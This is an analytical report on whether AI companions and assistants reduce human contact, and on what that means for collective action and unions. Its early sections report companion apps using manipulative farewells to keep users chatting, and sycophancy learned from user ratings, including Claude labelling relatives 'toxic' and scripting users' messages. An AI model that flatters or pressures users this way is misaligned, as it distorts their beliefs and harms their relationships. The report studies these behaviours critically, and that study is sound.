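In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was presumably low, because people normally write little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. Some people stayed to find out what the bot was about to reveal, and others stayed to object to being pressured.

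These experiments are good evidence that a design choice can keep people in a conversation they had decided to end. They are much weaker evidence that chatting with an AI replaces time with other people, since a few extra minutes of chat may replace sleep or television instead. If repeated every evening, those minutes could also reduce time with a partner, but the experiments didn't measure that.

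The tactics also carry a commercial risk. In the last experiment, they made participants more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. A company would probably still use them if it judged its designers by session length, but might not if it tracked how many customers remained after a year.

### Why chatbots flatter

A model can learn to agree with users without anyone planning it. Developers commonly ask people to compare or rate a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to score well. If a man who has quarrelled with his sister prefers an answer that calls her selfish to one that asks what he said to her, and enough raters share his preference, the training rewards taking the user's side. The result is sycophancy, the researchers' term for a habit of flattering or agreeing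 with users at the expense of accuracy.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, using software that classifies conversations while protecting users' privacy. They asked whether a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person went on to believe or do. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

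Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some, Claude called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story and told the user what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending such messages, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

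This differs from the displacement that the experiments measure. A couple who send each other messages written by Claude are still in contact, so a survey that counted their conversations would record no change. But relying on Claude might greatly change what they learn about each other and whether they could settle a dispute without help. Someone who cuts off a brother on a chatbot's advice, by contrast, has one fewer strong tie.

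Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than the average conversation. Users who rate conversations may be unusual, and they do so before they know how the advice turned out. They may also like being told what to do, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, a developer who trained on these ratings without correction would risk reinforcing disempowering behaviour. Developers might first try to guard against this with a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but that also looks unreliable, because such a model sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer.

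The ratings matter for regulating companions by what their makers intend, because a company could, without meaning to, produce a chatbot that turns users against their relatives just by giving people the answers they like.

### Companions that send users back to people

A companion could instead ask after the user's friends, suggest a phone call, or end the conversation at bedtime. Knox and colleagues cite the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet popular with children in the 1990s, as a precedent. A neglected Tamagotchi died, which upset its owner, but some that were well cared for found a mate and left. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could end or reduce contact with a similarly happy story. Cui Jingzi's *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (法治日报, 2026) proposes giving users separate controls over the features that most affect emotional attachment.

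Business structure could also help. Flourish, one of the six apps in the farewell study, is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a profit motive. Unlike the other five, it sold no premium extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues chose it as a contrast for reasons like these. But letting people leave an app without pressure only removes an obstacle to spending time with others, and does not give them people to see.

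No published trial appears to have tested whether a companion designed to encourage human contact actually increases it. The closest evidence is the six-week trial of a wellness companion for students, which can't show which feature, if any, made them feel more connected to their university. A better test would randomly assign people to two versions of a companion that differ only in whether it regularly prompts them to contact others, then count the people they met over several months. Companies could run this test at little cost because they already compare product versions this way.

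Prompts alone may not do much. People ignore good advice from friends, and a user annoyed by reminders to ring his sister can switch to an app without them. A company whose prompts worked would also lose some traffic. Prompts may work best for users who want human contact but lack confidence, such as the teenagers who already practise conversation with AI companions, because the product can help them prepare for it.

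### What the laws require

Two American states passed laws on AI companions in 2025. New York requires operators to have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that the companion is not human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a long session. California's SB 243 requires operators to take measures against suicidal content and to disclose that the bot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. It adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, including reminders every three hours to take a break.

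Neither law deals with isolation directly. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparative study by Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan, concludes that American law lets users decide how close they get to an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. This conclusion understates the disclosure rules but accurately describes how the law treats relationships with AI.

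China went further with measures on human-like AI interaction, which five government bodies issued in April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 10 forbids providers to make it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Article 8 forbids them to please users excessively and induce dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships. Article 19 requires them to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and not to obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This seems to cover many of the tactics in the farewell study.

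| Subject | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Detect it and refer users to crisis services | Prevent suicidal content and refer users to crisis services | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Disclosure | At the start and every three hours | Where users might be misled | For all users, with prominent reminders for those who seem dependent |
| Minors | No separate rules | Break reminders and limits on sexual content | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14 for other companions |
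| Long sessions | Repeated disclosure only | Break reminders for known minors | Reminder about time spent, every two hours |
| Leaving a chat | No rule | No rule | Prompt stop, with no obstruction |
| Replacing human contact | No rule | No rule | Forbidden as a goal of the service |

China's final rules keep the draft's ban on replacing social interaction but change its wording. In the draft that 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), China's internet regulator, published for comment, replacing social interaction could not be a "design goal". The final version says "service goal", and 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency's report, confirms the Chinese wording. The change looks deliberate because the same article of the draft listed design as the first stage at which providers had to set safety requirements, and the final text lists deployment instead. The new wording may cover decisions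 that a company makes after launch, such as retuning a companion to lengthen conversations, while putting less emphasis on how developers build it. However, Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), still describes the limit as one on product design.

Both wordings prohibit an aim, and few companies aim to replace their customers' friends. A firm that wants longer sessions, or trains on users' ratings, could reduce contact between people without intending to. Article 8 covers actual damage to relationships, but in the Japanese translation it applies only if the provider excessively pleased the user and induced dependence. The draft had banned services that damage relationships between people, without those conditions.

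Enforcement would also be difficult. Ma asks how a technical standard could make a ban on over-pleasing testable. Large providers must submit safety assessments covering matters such as user numbers, time spent and age, but the assessments don't have to cover users' relationships. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has suffered, though regulators can also order a service to stop.

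The measures may also miss the practical use of assistants, where the evidence of displacement is strongest. Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether the draft covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text applies to "continuous" emotional interaction and excludes tools for work, question-answering and study that don't involve it. The only one of these laws that mentions replacing human contact therefore doesn't cover a man who asks an assistant about his boiler instead of asking his neighbour.

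The final measures protect older people less than the draft would have, because they drop its ban on companions that imitate an elderly user's relatives. They encourage companionship services for the elderly but require providers to warn of risks and respond to requests for help. An app that plays a widow's absent son might comfort her, or it might make the real son feel less need to visit. In the second case, she would lose contact because of his behaviour, so a rule about her dependence on the app would not cover it.

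Disclosure, the requirement common to all three laws, is probably a weak remedy for isolation. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, expect dependence to become much less likely once users clearly know that they are talking to a machine, but they cite no evidence. People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI, a program, a machine" but still worried about what would happen to the chatbot if the user could no longer talk to it.

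Courts may address some designs that these laws do not cover. Duan and colleagues describe a Florida case against Character.AI in which a federal court declined, at an early stage, to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds. The court also treated product liability law as able to cover the app where the complaint concerned design defects. But plaintiffs in such cases must prove an injury, and a gradual loss of friends would be hard to establish in court.

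The first visible effect of the Chinese measures was that companies withdrew products. Doubao and Qwen closed their features for user-built AI characters and agents on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier, according to 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题*. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told them that the firms feared the cost of compliance and could not be sure what counted as emotional interaction, and that the effect of the rules was unknown. The closures give researchers an unusual opportunity to test whether AI companions displace human contact, because many people lost their AI characters at about the same time for reasons unrelated to their social lives. If these people saw more of others afterwards than similar users of services that stayed open, that would be evidence of displacement,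 provided they hadn't moved to another app.

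## How social ties make collective action possible

If AI leads people to see less of each other, this harms institutions only where groups need that contact to act. The theory of how contact helps groups act is the same for a union drive, an election campaign and a street protest, because in each case people decide whether to take part without being sure who else will. Much of this theory is mathematical models, which show how a loss of contact could stop a group from acting but not how often that happens.

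### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people "will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is quite small, or coercion or some other special device makes them (quoted by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom). He was rejecting social scientists' long-held assumption that people with a shared interest would organise to pursue it. Economists call the problem he described the collective action problem, and they call leaving the effort to others free riding.

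Collective action is harder in large groups. In the building with the broken boiler, a self-interested tenant will sign the letter only if her chance of providing the deciding signature is above one in fifteen, or about 7%. If each of her 19 neighbours has a 60% chance of signing, her chance is about 18%, so she signs. In a block of 2,000 tenants that needs 1,200 signatures, her chance is under 2%, so she doesn't. Free riders are also harder to punish in large groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that in an exchange between two people, either can refuse to go ahead if the other tries to free ride. If twelve tenants withdrew their letter because the other eight hadn't signed, they would leave themselves without heating too.

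Olson's special devices included benefits reserved for members, such as a union's insurance or legal help. But groups sometimes act without them. *The Structure and Dynamics of Movement Participation* (Kim and Bearman, 1997) presents a network model in which people who influence one another can set off a cascade of voluntary activism without such rewards or penalties.

### What ties add

The simplest way for an acquaintance to recruit someone is to ask. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest*, argue that networks often work more through explicit requests than through people copying those around them. People agree because they value their relationship with the person asking. Refusing a neighbour who watered the plants all August is more embarrassing than refusing a stranger with a clipboard. If the tenant would pay £25 to avoid that embarrassment, she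 will sign despite the £20 cost, even if she thinks her signature will change nothing.

Reputation extends this pressure over time, but only among people who expect to keep meeting. Neighbours remember who signed, and may be slower to lend a ladder to someone who didn't.

Promises change the calculation in a different way. If exactly twelve tenants each promise to sign provided that the other eleven do, every signature is decisive, because the letter fails if anyone backs out. Signing is then worth £280 to each tenant, provided they believe one another. People who have kept small promises to each other have some reason to believe a larger one.

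To act together, people also need to know what the others in their group know. Imagine three warehouse workers, Ann, Ben and Cara, each willing to confront the manager only if the other two come. They talk in pairs, so each learns that both of the others are willing. But Ann doesn't know whether Ben and Cara have spoken to each other. If they haven't, Ben may expect Cara to stay away and so stay away himself, which gives Ann good reason not to go. If all three talk together over lunch, they no longer have this doubt, because each sees the others hear that everyone is willing.

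An AI assistant can remove a reason for coworkers to talk to each other. A worker who asks ChatGPT whether her payslip is wrong may get a better answer than a colleague could give, but she doesn't find out that her colleague's payslip is wrong too. How often this happens is unknown.

### How one person can stop a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) produced the standard model of how people respond to each other's decisions. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they will join. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 were replaced by someone with a threshold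 of 2, only the first person would riot, because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters before joining.

The general rule is short. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Macy and Evtushenko note in *Threshold Models Revised* that Granovetter thereby shifted attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest varies among them. Granovetter's own calculations show why this matters. He gave the crowd thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and gradually increased the spread. The number of rioters crept up to about six, and then, at a standard deviation of about 12.2, jumped to nearly 100.

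Less contact might raise people's thresholds, because someone surrounded by strangers may wait for more of them to act first. Under the same formula with a standard deviation of 15, nearly everyone still joins when the average threshold rises from 25 to 28, but only about four people join when it reaches 30. A small loss of contact would therefore usually make little difference but would occasionally keep almost everyone from joining, so its average effect is a poor guide to what will happen in a given workplace or town.

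Friends can directly affect whether a person joins a collective action. Granovetter considered someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has, when 48 of 100 people have joined. Without friends in the crowd, she would stay out. But if she knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom have joined, and friends count double, she in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

But friends who hold back also count double. When Granovetter and his co-workers simulated friendships in the crowd that had stalled at one rioter, the number of rioters rarely rose above five or ten. In the crowd where all 100 had joined, almost any pattern of friendship kept the riot from spreading to everyone, and the most common result was a single rioter. So the model doesn't support the general claim that more contact produces more collective action. If most colleagues are afraid of the manager, contact between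 them may spread the fear.

Chance also affects whether people act together. Granovetter calculated what would happen in crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where people's thresholds for joining in were evenly spread from 0 to 99%. In 37% of the crowds nobody would be willing to start, and in another 14% one person would start and nobody would follow. Two offices with equally friendly staff could therefore behave very differently by chance, and a researcher would need to compare many offices to detect any effect of contact.

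### A petition among ten workers

In Granovetter's basic model, everyone can see what everyone else is doing, whereas employees mostly know what their own contacts are doing. An invented example shows the difference this makes. Ten workers, numbered 1 to 10, stand in a ring. Each knows the two nearest people on either side and will sign a petition once two of those four have signed. Workers 1 and 2 sign first. Workers 3 and 10 each know both of them, so they sign next. Worker 4 knows 2 and 3, and worker 9 knows 10 and 1, so they sign too, and the petition spreads until all ten have signed.

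If each worker knows only one person on either side, worker 3 still knows worker 2 but no longer knows worker 1. Only one of her contacts has signed instead of two, so she waits. Worker 10, on the other side, waits for the same reason, and the petition stops at two names.

This is an illustration, not evidence about real workplaces, and the result depends on the assumptions.

| Contacts on each side | What a worker needs before signing | Final signatures |
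|---|---|---|
| Two | Two contacts have signed | 10 |
| One | Two contacts have signed | 2 |
| One | One contact has signed | 10 |
| One | Half of her contacts have signed | 10 |
| Two, but 2 doesn't know 4, and 1 doesn't know 9 | Two contacts have signed | 4 |

If one signature is enough to persuade people, losing contacts slows the petition but does no lasting harm. Nor does it do harm if people respond to the share of their contacts who have signed, because someone with two contacts then needs only one of them to sign. If people need a fixed number of contacts to sign first, the damage depends on which ties disappear. The original ring has 20 ties, and losing any one of them makes no difference, because the petition can travel round the other way. Losing the two ties in the last row stops it at four signatures.

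Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, worked out the general case. They call the set of ties that joins one group of contacts to the next a bridge, and the number of ties in it the bridge's width. If each person needs *a* contacts to have adopted a behaviour before adopting it, the behaviour can pass along a ring only if the bridge contains at least a(a + 1)/2 ties. If everyone has *z* contacts, the widest bridge contains z(z + 2)/8 ties. In the petition example both numbers are three, so the bridge has no spare ties. If everyone had ten contacts, the bridge would contain 15 ties and the petition would still need only three.

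People with many overlapping contacts can lose some of them and still act together. If contact between Americans was already falling before ChatGPT, they may be able to lose fewer of these contacts than they once could. Time-use surveys can't confirm this because they record hours spent with others, not whether a person's contacts know each other.

### Why news and risky action spread differently

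People need to hear a piece of news from only one source before they can pass it on. For example, a worker who hears from a cousin at another factory that its staff have won a pay rise can tell others at once. Weak ties spread such news well because they often connect groups that otherwise have no contact.

Centola and Macy argue that people want several others to have adopted a costly, risky or controversial behaviour before they do. They call this a complex contagion. Hearing about a strike five times from the same cousin isn't enough, because he is only one source. Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need more than one source. Joining becomes safer or more worthwhile as numbers grow, a doubtful claim is more believable when several people make it, friends' involvement makes an action seem more legitimate, and excitement builds when people gather.

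People who share friends hear the same news from several of them. This repetition may be an inefficient way to spread news, but it persuades people to take a risk. A tie to a distant acquaintance usually provides only one such source. Centola told Undark, a science magazine, that weak ties spread information well but that people need more than awareness to adopt a complex behaviour.

Ties can overlap without being close. Six people on one shift who know each other slightly can each get encouragement from five others, while a closest friend in another city is only one source. An assistant that answers the small questions those six used to ask each other could therefore weaken their ability to organise without ending any close friendships, and a survey that counted only close friends would not detect the change.

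*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) challenges Centola and Macy's conclusion. In their simplest model, nobody acts before reaching the threshold, but real people sometimes do. If even a few act early, a single distant tie can occasionally carry a behaviour into a new group, where local ties then spread it, and distant ties speed up the overall spread. Suppose that in the ring where each of the ten workers knows one person on either side, anyone with one signed contact has a 10% chance of signing in a given week. Instead of stopping at two names, the petition reaches all ten after about eight months on average, compared with four weeks in the better-connected ring if each round takes a week. In this version, lost ties only delay the petition, but the delay could still defeat a campaign with a deadline.

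### Who went to Mississippi

The best-known evidence on ties and risky action comes from Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that brought mostly white northern students to Mississippi to help register Black voters. Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers in its first days. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism*, the sociologist Doug McAdam (1986) used the project's application forms to compare 720 people who went with 241 who applied but didn't go. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants.

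McAdam wrote in *Freedom Summer* (1988), as quoted in *Activism and social linkages* (Milan, 2017), that the volunteers were not appreciably more committed to the cause than the people who stayed away, so greater commitment doesn't explain the difference. Ties also seemed to help activism last. The volunteers still active two decades later had stronger links to organisations and other activists than those who had stopped.

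This is reasonably good evidence that ties help people act on beliefs they already hold. The information about ties came from application forms, so the students' trip can't have created them. But students with activist friends may have differed from the others in other ways, such as how much their parents supported them. The study also covers only people who had already volunteered.

The participants stood out for their ties to other people who were going. A student with dozens of friends who all opposed the trip might have been more likely to stay home. If AI companions displaced human contact, they would therefore weaken a movement mainly where they removed contact between potential members. Less contact with disapproving relatives could even make joining easier.

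Not every protest depends on existing friendships. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, activists in two larger communities recruited through friendship networks, while those in two others relied more on alliances between people with the same grievance. A sudden threat to everyone nearby can apparently make recruitment less dependent on friendships.

### Mobilising people who do not know each other

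A stronger objection is that digital tools let people find and join a cause without knowing anyone in it. On the night of the 2016 US election, a retired lawyer in Hawaii used Facebook to propose a march. About ten weeks later, several million people took part in the Women's March across the United States.

In *Small Change* (2010), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell dismissed the potential of social media, contrasting it with the civil rights movement. According to Common Dreams' *Is Social Networking Useless for Social Change?* (2010), he argued that movements need both strong ties and hierarchical organisations to impose change on powerful opponents. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci replied in Technosociology's *What Gladwell Gets Wrong* that weak and strong ties support each other. She considered scale the harder problem, since many issues are global while people's social lives are mostly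 local.

Online networks can also provide the repeated encouragement that risky action needs. *Complex contagions* (2022) notes that wide bridges, or multiple ties between groups, can form between distant groups on sites such as Facebook, where a user may see several friends join the same cause. Invitations on Facebook often come through people the user already knows, so a large online protest doesn't prove that ties are unnecessary.

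In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), Tufekci argued that digital tools can assemble huge crowds quickly, but that movements formed this way often struggle to last. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and a sound system, and in doing so learned to make decisions together and settle disputes. A movement that fills a square within days has not had this practice, and may not know what to do when the government refuses its demands or offers a compromise. Her evidence comes mainly from case studies, so it is hard to separate the lack of organisation from other causes of failure, such as repression.

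Some campaigns don't need to last long to succeed. In September 2025, young Nepalis who had organised largely online forced their prime minister to resign within two days of their first mass protest. Endurance matters more when an opponent can wait, as an employer often can during a strike.

AI could make organising even easier. It can draft a petition, translate it for colleagues who speak other languages, and answer questions about employment law at any hour. It probably saves the most time for the person who starts a campaign, since organisers put in far more time than those who sign. More people willing to start could make up for missing ties. In the ring where each worker knows one person on either side, five starters in alternate places are enough to bring in the other five.

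AI does less to reduce the risk of joining. If £5 of the tenant's £20 cost is time and £15 is the landlord's goodwill, a tool that saves her all of that time only lowers the chance she needs from one in fifteen to one in twenty. Software could help more by collecting conditional promises, as the crowdfunding site Kickstarter does when it charges backers only if a project reaches its target. But a frightened tenant can still break her promise to withhold rent, whereas a website can charge a backer's card automatically. Landlords can also use AI, for example to write each of the twenty tenants a separate offer that discourages them from signing.

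## Collective bargaining: workplace ties and the power to withhold labour

An American worker who wants a union usually has to persuade about half of her colleagues to support it, often while her employer campaigns against it. So if reduced contact between people harms any institution, it is likely to harm collective bargaining. Workers' bargaining power depends on both their solidarity, meaning their willingness to act together and keep going, and their leverage over the employer. AI could weaken each of these separately.

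### From a conversation to a contract

A union campaign usually starts with workers talking to each other. A warehouse worker might learn, for example, that her manager also sends her colleagues home early without pay. A few of them form an organising group and approach the rest. As the economist Suresh Naidu explains in *Is There Any Future for a US Labor Movement?* (2022), at least 30% of the workers the union would represent must then sign cards asking for an election. If a majority votes for the union, the employer must negotiate in good faith but doesn't have to agree to a contract, and the two sides reach one only about half the time. After a year without a contract, workers can petition to remove the union.

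Personal ties matter most before the employer knows about the campaign. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, most organisers won't go public until at least 70% of the workforce has signed cards. Waiting makes sense because managers who hear of a campaign start arguing against it, often to the same influential workers the organisers rely on. A worker who signs early has to trust the colleague who gave her the card not to tell a supervisor.

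Strikes depend heavily on workplace ties, more so than union elections, where the ballot is secret. Everyone can see who strikes, each striker loses pay, and workers don't want to walk out if too few others will join them to disrupt the business.

In 2020, Naidu and others asked workers how likely they would be to strike, sign a petition or take similar action if a given share of their co-workers were willing to do the same, and varied that share at random. Workers' willingness was about half a point higher on a four-point scale when all of their co-workers were willing than when none were. This supports the basic assumption of threshold models and counts against the simplest account of free riding, in which people hold back once enough others have volunteered. But the question was hypothetical, and people may behave differently when their own jobs are at risk.

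### Organising through the best-connected workers

The most detailed evidence on ties within a campaign comes from Walmart. *Workplace Networks and the Dynamics of Worker Organizing* (Shepherd, Roskill and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 81,000 notes that organisers for OUR Walmart, an employees' association, wrote after talking to staff at 120 stores between 2010 and 2015. The association didn't seek legal recognition as a union, but its members signed a card and agreed to pay $5 a month. The researchers used the names in the notes to work out which workers the organisers believed to be well connected, and whether the organisers had spent most of their time with them.

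At a store in Pico Rivera, California, an employee whom the researchers call Juan put the organisers off for months, at one point because he didn't want to be the first to sign. Lorena, who worked in the bakery, also held back because she was afraid of losing her job. A month later, a well-connected colleague, Dora, brought her to a meeting and got her to sign. The organisers contacted 170 workers at the store and ended with 118 members. At a store in Federal Way, Washington, organisers put in about as much work and contacted 326 workers, but they didn't keep up with the best-connected ones and ended with 83 members.

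Across all the stores, Shepherd and colleagues estimated that signed cards would rise by 103% to 194% if organisers went from ignoring workers' connections to following them perfectly. The highest store scored only 0.56 on a scale where 1 means perfect following. A more realistic improvement of one standard deviation, or 0.21, is associated with about 16% to 25% more cards, which is four to six extra members at an average store.

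Even this may overstate the effect. Enthusiastic workers introduce organisers to their friends, so a store with many enthusiasts could have both better-connected names in the notes and more signed cards. The researchers tried to address this by comparing regional teams with different organising habits. They found an effect at least as large, but the teams may have differed in other ways.

Organisers also created ties, for example by inviting two colleagues to the same meeting. They could therefore replace some of the contact that AI removed, but it would take time. Naidu argues that organising is already slow because people have to persuade colleagues one conversation at a time, and that people who are good at it can usually earn more doing something else.

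### Ties and strikes

Unions have long spread through personal contact. *Contagious Collectivities* (Hedström, 1994) studied where Swedes founded local unions between 1890 and 1940. It extended threshold models to include distance, because people mostly know others who live nearby. It found that unions spread contagiously from place to place. But neighbouring towns often have similar industries, so they might have formed unions at similar times without influencing each other.

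Melander (2019), in *Trains of thought*, offers better evidence that contact mattered, because he used the expansion of Sweden's railways as a natural experiment. He found that easier travel was a key reason that grassroots movements for democracy, including trade unions, spread. Trains also carried newspapers and brought new jobs, so they are still an imperfect measure of how much people met.

Studies of individual strikers reach a similar conclusion. *Status, networks, and social movement participation* (Dixon and Roscigno, 2003) compared workers who joined a strike by an American communications union with colleagues who didn't. Workers' ties to the people they worked alongside affected who joined, as did race, income and occupation.

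Strikes can also create ties. *Social Networks and Strike Participation* (Ertan, Siciliano and colleagues, 2021) examines the 2007–08 strike by Hollywood writers, a fragmented workforce. Writers formed new ties on the picket lines, partly with whoever was near them, and their participation depended heavily on these changing networks. Ties formed outside work can also support collective action. Naidu cites research on Paris, where workers in 1848 mixed mainly within their crafts and strikes varied by craft. By 1871 their ties were based in neighbourhoods, and participation in the Paris Commune varied by neighbourhood.

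*Social Networks and the Spread of Strikes* combines records of American strikes from 2021 to 2024 with data on Facebook connections between counties. Strikes spread mainly between counties whose residents were connected, more than between counties that were close together or had similar industries or politics. A 1% increase in a county's exposure to strikes through these connections went with 2.3% more strike activity at the same time and 0.8% more later. The later increase is better evidence that strikes spread through social ties, because a national union that calls workers out at many sites on the same day could raise strike activity in connected counties at once, even if nobody heard about it from a friend.

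### Workers who rarely meet

Drivers for ride-hailing apps have no shared workplace, so they show what can happen to organising when work seldom brings colleagues together. In Jakarta, Grab and Gojek drivers still built tightly organised groups, which Qadri's *Algorithmized Not Atomized* (2023) traces partly to older local traditions of mutual aid. For *The Role of Digital Communities in Organizing Gig Workers*, Maffie (2020) surveyed 450 ride-hail drivers and found that the more often they interacted with other drivers online, the more they thought unions could achieve and the more interested they were in joining a drivers' association. Drivers who already favoured organising may simply have spent more time in online drivers' groups.

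In both cases workers found each other, in person or online. Naidu thinks the internet is good for sharing information and money, but has not yet replaced the relationships people build by working together. One of the Walmart teams, in Central Florida, found likely supporters in online groups and then met them in person.

Working from home can weaken employees' bargaining position for reasons unrelated to friendship. *Spatial Control, Precarity, and Union Resistance in Digital Remote Work* draws on interviews, focus groups and a survey of American and Canadian call centre staff. Because many preferred working from home, managers' power over where they worked became a new form of control, and it could make their jobs less secure. A study that found weaker unions among remote workers would therefore have to separate this effect from that of lost contact between coworkers.

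### Asking Claude instead of a colleague

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. A prominent theme was that staff now went first to Claude with questions they once took to colleagues. One senior engineer was sad to hear from junior staff less often, but thought they now learned faster. About half of those who discussed collaboration in their team said it hadn't changed.

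One Anthropic employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude, but also reported asking far more questions than before. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks fifty in all, 85% of them to Claude. Colleagues would still get seven or eight, so contact would fall by about a quarter, not 85%. Anthropic did not count actual conversations, and staff who build an AI model are not typical users. But models have improved a great deal since the survey, so people may now ask them an even larger share of their questions.

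A large experiment suggests otherwise. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,000 office workers at many companies, half of whom received an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software. Over six months, those who used it spent about three fewer hours a week on email, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. They may have written the same messages faster, in which case they had no less contact with colleagues. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's because the researchers used random assignment and software records. But the tool was an early version, and meetings are probably the last kind of contact to disappear, since one person can't cancel them alone. The software also doesn't record quick questions across a desk, which are easier to replace.

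What workers ask chatbots about also matters. Business Report's *When AI becomes your favorite coworker* mentions earlier reporting that young workers ask chatbots, instead of managers or peers, about benefits and careers. Colleagues are more likely to discover a shared grievance when they compare health insurance than when they discuss a software bug. Even if chatbots replace only a small share of workplace conversation, they could therefore remove some of the talk that starts union campaigns.

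No published study appears to have tested whether using AI companions or workplace assistants changes people's support for unions or their willingness to join one or strike. Young American adults are the heaviest users of chatbots and the age group most favourable to unions. *Unions Reach Decades High Approval Rating* (2026), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, cites a Gallup poll in which 77% of those aged 18 to 34 approved of unions. A comparison between age groups can't show how AI affects anyone's views, but it gives no sign that chatbots have made young people hostile to unions.

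Researchers could test fairly easily whether workplace assistants discourage organising. Large companies often introduce software at some sites before others, and petitions for union elections are public in the United States. If the sites that got an assistant first later had fewer petitions than similar sites, that would be evidence that assistants discourage organising. Petitions are rare, so researchers would need thousands of sites.

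### What a strike threat is worth

A strike threat works when the employer expects a strike to cost more than a settlement. Suppose a company expects a strike to last ten days and cost it $1 million a day, and believes there is an 80% chance that the strikers will hold out. For simplicity, assume that a strike which collapses costs the company nothing. The expected cost is then

chance the strike holds × daily loss × days = 0.8 × $1 million × 10 = $8 million.

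If the workers hardly know each other, the chance that they hold out might fall by half. If AI can do most of their work during a strike, the employer's daily loss might fall to $250,000.

| Chance the strike holds | Daily loss of $1 million | Daily loss of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $8 million | $2 million |
| 40% | $4 million | $1 million |

Suppose the union's demand would cost the company $3 million. The company would settle if it expected to lose $8 million or $4 million, but not if it expected to lose $2 million or $1 million. Halving solidarity would therefore not change the outcome, but cutting the daily loss would. If the demand would cost $5 million, either change alone would lead the company to refuse.

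In this example, AI that covers for strikers weakens the threat as much as a loss of ties that cuts the chance of the strike holding from 80% to 20%. AI also makes solidarity less valuable. Raising that chance from 40% to 80% adds $4 million to the threat when a day's strike costs $1 million, but only $1 million when it costs $250,000. Workers who know that software can cover for them also have less reason to strike, so lost leverage can reduce solidarity.

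The sum leaves out some sources of pressure. Hertel-Fernandez, Naidu and Reich (2019), in a paper on teachers' strikes, note that a strike's success doesn't depend only on the costs that workers impose. When teachers strike, a school district may lose little revenue, but parents have to find childcare and may complain to politicians. AI that could teach a class of seven-year-olds might not be able to look after them, so a strike could still leave parents needing childcare.

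AI could even increase the leverage of the workers who remain, though this wouldn't help those who have lost their jobs. If twenty technicians maintain a system that does the work of four hundred clerks, a walkout by the technicians might stop all that work, and twenty people are easier to organise than four hundred.

### What unions have won on AI

Hollywood's unions won the best-known contract terms on AI in 2023, after writers struck for 148 days and actors for 118. The writers' contract allows AI, but studios can't require writers to use it or count AI-generated text as source material, which would reduce a writer's credit and pay. Studios must also tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. The actors won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas, computer-generated versions of a performer's face or voice. Both contracts ran until mid-2026, so the unions had to revisit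 these terms when AI had become far more capable.

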